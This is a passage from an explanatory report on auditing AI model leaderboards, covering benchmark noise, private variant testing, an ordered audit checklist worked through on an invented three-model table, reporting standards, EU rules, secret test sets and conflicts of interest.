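variance of the average = ¼ ( V₁/n₁ + V₂/n₂ )

If item variances are equal, the noise from each benchmark is inversely proportional to its number of items. MMLU has 10.6 times as many items as GSM8K, so GSM8K contributes 91% of the noise. The variants' results had a correlation of 0.94 on MMLU but only 0.40 on GSM8K, so the correlation between their averages is close to 0.40.

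This affects any suite that averages benchmarks of very different sizes, even if nobody tests in private. Doubling GSM8K would take 1,319 new items and reduce the standard error of the average by about a quarter, while doubling MMLU would take 14,042 new items and reduce it by about 2%.

The 91% depends on treating each item as an independent draw. But MMLU's items come from 57 subjects, and a model that is good at one law question is likely to be good at others. When Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects instead of single items, the correlation between the averages rose from 0.46 to 0.92. Resampling items suits a reader who wants to know how the models would do on new questions from the same subjects. If the reader also cares about other subjects, resampling subjects is more appropriate, and hidden testing then matters less.

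### The audit of 394 neighboring pairs

Yang and Chen applied their method to every pair of adjacently ranked models among 395 on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of the 394 pairs, the lead was too small to pass an ordinary significance test, even if the developer had tried only one model. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. If two models were equally good, one chosen in advance would lead the other by at least that much 43% of the time.

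So hidden testing could affect only three pairs. With an assumed 27 variants and a lowest correlation of 0.56, two of the three leads were no longer supported. In the third pair, the two models' results were so alike that the formula didn't apply at that correlation. A simpler correction, which multiplies the chance of a lucky lead by 27 and works for any correlation, still supported this lead. Some leads are large enough to remain supported under every version of the correction, as the fourth-placed model's lead was on the second version of the leaderboard.

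The figure of 391 mainly reflects how crowded the table was. With 395 models in one list, neighbors are bound to have close scores, and a test of models 50 places apart would have found many more clear differences. The audit also covers a different leaderboard from the one where Singh and colleagues found private testing. Sampling error alone is enough reason to ignore the order of most neighbors on such a table.

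### What outsiders can't find out

Singh and colleagues could count Arena's private variants only because those variants had to appear on a public website. When a benchmark's items are public, a developer can run any number of variants on its own computers, and even the leaderboard's operator won't know. The losing scores also stay hidden, so no outsider can measure how similar the variants were or separate the real gain from luck.

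Knowing how many variants a developer tested may not be enough, because Yang and Chen's method also assumes that the developer fixed its list of variants before seeing any results. The method's guarantee no longer holds if the developer tested three variants, studied what voters liked and then built three more. Yang and Chen therefore suggest that operators ask for the number of variants and a record of how and when the developer fixed the list. An evaluator with every variant's results could correct the winner's lead directly.

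Fresh data makes some of this disclosure unnecessary. If an operator tests the released model on new items, or rates it only on votes cast after its release, luck in the private test can't raise the new score, however many variants the developer tried. But if the developer trained the model on Arena's prompts, the model will keep that advantage in fresh votes from the same visitors. An outsider would need the developer's training records to know this had happened, or results from a different group of users to see whether the advantage carries over.

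## Auditing a published ranking from start to finish

An audit tests a specific published claim, such as "model A ranks first". An auditor should first correct the scores, then find out how much the ranking depends on the evaluator's choices, and only then ask whether luck could explain the remaining leads. The scores come first because if a server crash made a model fail ten tasks, a confidence interval around its score doesn't correct that error.

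### The order of checks

| Check | Records needed | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read a sample of replies | Items, answer key, saved replies | Cut-off replies, misread answers, wrong keys | Faults too rare to appear in the sample |
| 2. Count invalid responses | Saved replies or error logs for every item | Scores lowered by crashes or unreadable answers | Whether the model or the harness was at fault |
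| 3. Re-score the replies | Saved replies, scoring code | Results that depend on the extractor or grader | Answers the model never got to write |
| 4. Vary the settings | Access to the models, money for new runs | An order that depends on the prompt or harness | Which setting suits a particular user |
| 5. Re-weight and drop benchmarks | Every model's score on every benchmark | A winner that depends on the weights or on one benchmark | Weakness in a skill that no benchmark tests |
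| 6. Remove models | The same scores, and the rule for combining them | An order that depends on who else is in the table | Faults in the scores themselves |
| 7. Compute intervals | Per-item results | Leads that luck could explain | Errors that recur on every run |
| 8. Ask about private variants | The developer's own records | Leads inflated by picking the best of many variants | Variants that the developer doesn't disclose |

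Reading a sample of the replies comes first because it takes little time and can make later work pointless. A random sample of 50 will miss a fault that affects 5% of items only about 8% of the time, but will miss one that affects 1% of items about 60% of the time. The sample should include passes as well as failures, because graders make mistakes in both directions.

The auditor should re-score before varying the settings, because a faulty extractor would misread any new replies the auditor paid for. After any repair, the auditor has to redo every later calculation from the new scores. The question about private variants can wait until the end because it matters only if a lead has survived every other check.

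An auditor with only the published table of scores can re-weight the benchmarks and remove models, but can do little else. With per-item results, they can also compute proper uncertainty intervals, and with saved replies, they can run the first three checks. Varying the settings is the only check that always requires new runs.

### An invented leaderboard

Suppose a leaderboard gives equal weight to three benchmarks and publishes this table:

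| Model | Knowledge (1,000 items) | Mathematics (500 items) | Agent tasks (100 items) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 61 | 54 | 65.7 |
| B | 80 | 64 | 52 | 65.3 |
| C | 79 | 60 | 41 | 60.0 |

The auditor reads some replies and finds agent runs by model C that stop in the middle of a task. The error log lists 15 such runs, all timeouts, and none for A or B. The auditor can calculate the largest possible effect before rerunning anything. If C had passed all 15, it would have scored 56 on the agent tasks and averaged 65.0, still short of first place. But the timeouts could account for most of its gap to the leaders.

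Next, the auditor must find out why the runs timed out. If the leaderboard had announced a time limit and C worked too slowly, C's agent score of 41 should stand. But the log shows that the evaluator's server was overloaded, so the auditor reruns the 15 tasks. C passes nine, which raises its agent score to 50 and its average to 63.0.

Rerunning tasks can itself be unfair. Agents sometimes fail a task and then pass it on a second attempt, so a model that gets to retry its failures will tend to score higher. The auditor therefore reruns only the tasks that the server interrupted, accepts the first completed attempt, and would have done the same for A and B.

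Suppose that re-scoring the saved replies and trying another prompt change nothing. The auditor then turns to the weights. A beats B by 2 points on knowledge and 2 on agent tasks, and loses by 3 on mathematics. If mathematics has weight w, A's overall lead is

2(1 − w) − 3w = 2 − 5w

A therefore leads only if mathematics has less than 40% of the weight. Equal weighting gives mathematics 33%, so A's first place depends on a fairly small difference in weighting. Dropping the agent tasks, the smallest benchmark, puts B ahead by 72.0 to 71.5, and dropping the knowledge questions puts B ahead by 58.0 to 57.5. A stays ahead only if the dropped benchmark is mathematics.

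C still scores below both rivals on every benchmark after the repair, so no choice of weights would move it out of third place. Removing C wouldn't change the order of A and B, because the leaderboard averages raw scores.

Luck is the next question. On each item, one model can do better than another by 1, do worse by 1, or get the same result. If any two models differ on 20% of items, the variance of this difference is about 0.20 per item, and the standard error of a gap between two averages is

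⅓ × √( 0.20/1,000 + 0.20/500 + 0.20/100 ) = 0.017

or 1.7 points. In a real audit, the auditor would take the 20% from the per-item results for each pair of models.

In the published table, A led C by 5.7 points, or 3.3 standard errors, which is strong evidence that A was better. After the repair, the lead is 2.7 points, or 1.6 standard errors, and a 95% interval runs from a 0.7-point lead for C to a 6.0-point lead for A. Nine agent tasks out of 1,600 items changed the lead this much because equal weighting makes each agent task count as much as ten knowledge questions. A's lead over B is only 0.2 standard errors.

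The weights affect the uncertainty as well as the averages. If every item counted equally, A would lead C by 2.4 points with a standard error of 1.1, and the lead would again look significant, mainly because the 100 agent tasks would make up only a sixteenth of the score. An auditor shouldn't switch to those weights to get a firmer result. Adding agent tasks would be better, because the current ones account for 77% of the noise in the average, and 400 more would reduce the standard error from 1.7 points to about 1.1.

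Finally, the auditor could ask how many variants of A its developer had tested, but the answer wouldn't help to decide between A and B, because a lead of 0.2 standard errors is negligible even with only one variant. The auditor should report C's corrected average, that first place is unresolved between A and B, and that the test doesn't reliably separate C from either. The report should also include the 40% break-even weight, since readers who care mostly about mathematics may prefer B.

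### The records behind a score

Most published scores come with too little information for an audit like this. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. They grouped the results by model, benchmark and metric, and 96.5% of the groups lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. The limit on reply length was missing from 95.6%, and the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words from 93.9%.

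On the project's website, the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* gives a lower figure for a larger collection: 78% of 134,652 combinations leave at least one setting undisclosed. By either count, an outsider usually can't repeat the test without guessing at least one setting.

For the 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark that both developers and outside evaluators had reported, developers disclosed none of the basic settings, while outside evaluators disclosed an average of 16.6%. Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of all pairs. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which several organizations had reported the same metric, and the scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of them. Some of those differences may be due to chance, since the 5% threshold doesn't adjust for the number of items in a benchmark.

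Several of the same researchers run a shared collection of results, launched in February 2026. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard file that records who ran a test, how they accessed the model, which settings they used, and whether a higher score is better. An optional second file holds the prompt, reply and score for each item. Converters produce these files from the logs of HELM, lm-eval-harness and Inspect AI, three widely used harnesses. By May 2026, the collection covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

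The collection keeps contradictory results. For example, evaluators have reported MMLU scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA 65B because they used different harnesses. A reader who sees only one of these scores in a table can't tell that the other exists.

Batzner and colleagues also tested whether they could use the files to find faults. They reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared their results with the official ones item by item. On one reasoning test, the official replies from the Pythia models were empty and scored zero, while the new replies contained text and earned low but nonzero scores. An average of zero would have looked like the result of a weak model. On a product-matching test, the two runs used different examples although they followed the same recipe, so their scores weren't comparable.

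The files can show that two runs disagree but may not reveal why, especially if nobody recorded how the model was served. The format only partially supports votes between pairs of answers, so it is less useful for auditing a ranking like Arena's. The second file, which holds the per-item results, is optional. If a contributor submits only an average, an auditor has little more than the published table to work with.

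*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should routinely release per-item results. They already have this data when they finish a test, and many discard it after calculating the average. The paper introduces OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million replies from 444 models.

One of its examples is a set of deduction puzzles from a benchmark called bAbI. A typical puzzle states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. When the researchers grouped the puzzles by the pattern of models' results, the groups largely matched the answers. All 240 puzzles with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. The scores therefore seem to depend partly on a model's ability to deduce and partly on which animal it tends to name, and an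 average score could not show this.

Per-item results can also help identify bad items. An auditor can correlate models' results on one item with their scores on the rest of the test. A negative correlation means that models that do well on the other items tend to fail this one, which may indicate a wrong answer key. The auditor would still need to check the item, because it may instead test a different skill. This method needs results from dozens of models.

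### Operators, audit trails and the law

Many leaderboard operators couldn't supply these records to an auditor. In *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)*, Zhao, Bangash and colleagues (2024) studied the workflows of 1,045 leaderboards by reading their documentation and contacting operators. About 62% listed results from outside sources, such as scores in research papers. An operator who copies a score from a paper usually doesn't have the model's replies to read or re-score.

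The study sorted recurring faults into eight types, including missing, confusing and mismatched information. One leaderboard listed hundreds of scores as −1, an impossible value. Another published scores from prompts with ten worked examples as if the prompts had contained none. A third filed HumanEval, a programming test, under image classification. An auditor can find faults like these before reading any model replies, by comparing the table with its documentation. The examples don't show how often such faults change which model ranks first.

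Ganhotra's proposed audit trail would make leaderboard operators do some of this work themselves. Ganhotra wants every operator to publish a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks, along with how people reviewed the tasks, which ones they removed, what unstated requirements the tests contain, what the operator did to limit leakage, and how much uncertainty remains. *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, has accepted the article.

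He would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on a test called Expert-SWE (Internal), compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It gave no results for other companies' models and didn't describe how it had built or checked the test, so outsiders can't carry out any of the eight checks on a score like this.

The proposed trail mostly covers the tasks. Berriche and colleagues recommend releasing what an auditor needs to check the run itself: the exact prompt, the model version, the settings, working code for extraction and scoring, the rule for unreadable replies, and the share of invalid replies. Even with both sets of records, an auditor would need the developer to disclose the number of private variants.

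The law increasingly relies on benchmark results but barely addresses how to audit rankings. Eriksson and colleagues note that under the EU's AI Act, benchmarks are expected to inform requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk systems. Developers must also test general-purpose models that carry systemic risk. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published final version of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* describes the testing rules in a code that the Commission published in July 2025. Developers can follow the code or show in another way that they comply. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026.

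The code also requires developers to use independent external evaluators, with exceptions. According to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer can avoid this requirement by showing that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, and comparable benchmark performance is part of the evidence. A faulty benchmark score could therefore help a developer avoid an outside evaluation that might have found the fault. These duties apply to developers, not to the operators of public leaderboards.

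Standards for the tests themselves are recent and mostly voluntary. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) wrote that the EU was the only jurisdiction to require evaluations of general-purpose models, and that no standards existed for their quality. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collected practices that might make results valid and repeatable. NIST invited comments until 31 March 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft of voluntary practices. The International Network's guide, NAAIMES (2026), explains how to run automated tests but doesn't cover how to interpret the results, so a team could follow it and still present a one-point lead as a win.

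### Secret questions

There is a strong case for keeping a test private to prevent leakage, since models have reproduced fixes from public coding benchmarks. NIST has launched a program that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that this is meant to give more objective results than public benchmarks do. But private answer keys contain errors too, and outsiders can't check the keys to find them.

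Lin, Campos and colleagues, who ran leaderboards for the MS MARCO search benchmark, note in *Fostering Coopetition While Plugging Leaks* (2022) that every submission leaks some information about the hidden test data. A team can submit several versions, keep the changes that raise the score, and gradually fit its system to questions it has never seen.

An operator can release some records without releasing the questions. With a table of passes and failures under anonymous item numbers, readers can compute intervals, re-weight the benchmarks and remove models, but they can't find a wrong answer key or a misread reply. If the questions are public and only the answers are secret, the table can also reveal answers. For example, a developer that knows its model chose B on item 12, and sees that the model passed that item, learns that the answer is B.

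*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* suggests three compromises: withholding some items, giving access only to verified researchers, and publishing items after a delay. Verified access is the most useful for a current ranking, because an independent auditor can read the questions while developers still can't. A delayed release lets anyone check the ranking, but perhaps only after newer models have replaced the ones in it. The paper also argues that published items help developers remove test questions from their training data, but this works only if the developers want to remove them.

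Even researchers who favor openness sometimes withhold test items. Berriche and colleagues share their overall scores and settings through Every Eval Ever but leave question-level content out of those files for ethical reasons.

### Cost

Repeating other people's tests is expensive. Batzner and colleagues estimate that reproducing the runs in their collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting agent tests, repeated runs and human grading, which would add much more. Reusing saved replies avoids most of this expense. In the invented audit, correcting C's score required new runs of only 15 agent tasks.

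Converting, checking and storing the files still takes work, which may be a burden with little reward for a small academic team. Teams that run large leaderboards have less of an excuse, because they have already paid for the model runs and converters exist for the common harnesses.

### Conflicts of interest

An evaluator that earns money from the companies whose models it ranks, as Arena does, has a reason to please them, though that alone doesn't show bias. Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 110 studies of benchmarks' shortcomings. They list misaligned incentives among the systemic problems and say that commercial competition shapes benchmarking.

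An evaluator could favor a client without falsifying a score. In the invented leaderboard, it was fair to rerun the interrupted tasks, which raised C's average by three points. But an evaluator paid by C's developer might search C's logs for crashes and never open A's. Each correction would be justified, but the ranking would still favor C. The evaluator should therefore publish its rules for reruns and corrections in advance, apply them to every model, and disclose which ranked companies pay it. Every Eval Ever records whether a developer or a third party ran a test, but the developer may be the third party's customer.

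Auditors can also have a stake in the results, as OpenAI, Datacurve and Arena's critics at Cohere did. Their findings may still be right, but readers can give them more weight if outsiders have the records to repeat the work. Outsiders had some of those records in each of these cases.

### The auditor's own choices

An audit replaces some of the evaluator's choices with the auditor's. Berriche and colleagues tested two ways of scoring RedSage-Bench, the largest of their cybersecurity benchmarks. When a program extracted answers from written replies, Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% and Gemma-4 scored 45.7%. When the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the answer options, Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% and Gemma-4 scored 86.6%. They consider neither method better in every case, so an auditor could put either model ahead by choosing between them.

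Grading rules leave similar room for judgment. In one task, the model has to name the hacking group behind an attack, and some groups have several names (APT28 is also called Fancy Bear). Scores differed by up to 70 points depending on whether the rule accepted only exact names, names of related groups, or something in between. Berriche and colleagues therefore describe their harness as a tool for exposing such choices rather than a universally correct evaluator.

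Auditors can also report results selectively. A changed winner attracts more attention than an unchanged one, and an auditor who tries 20 alternative rules will probably find one that changes a close ranking. Like evaluators, auditors should decide on their checks before seeing any results, report the checks that changed nothing, and separate corrections of clear mistakes from changes that reasonable people could dispute. In the invented audit, restoring C's interrupted runs was a correction, but giving mathematics more weight would have been open to dispute.

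### The case for a simple ranking

Few readers have time to audit a ranking. All the policy specialists interviewed by Reuel and colleagues said that people in their field need clear conclusions because they can't piece together technical details. Zhao and colleagues give the example of an engineer at a mid-sized company that needs a coding model but lacks the resources to test the candidates. For her, a rough ranking is better than none, and it will often be right about models that are far apart.

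Without rankings, she would probably rely more on developers' announcements, which are a worse guide because they often cover different benchmarks. A public leaderboard at least gives every model the same test. A full audit also takes time, and the leading models may be out of date when it is finished.

These are good arguments for keeping the ranking simple to read, but not for withholding the records behind it. Evaluation Cards has a plain-language view for general readers and a detailed one for researchers, both drawn from the same data. A leaderboard could likewise show A and B as tied for first, explain why in one sentence, and link to the per-item results. The engineer would still get her answer in a few seconds, and she could reasonably choose the cheaper model.
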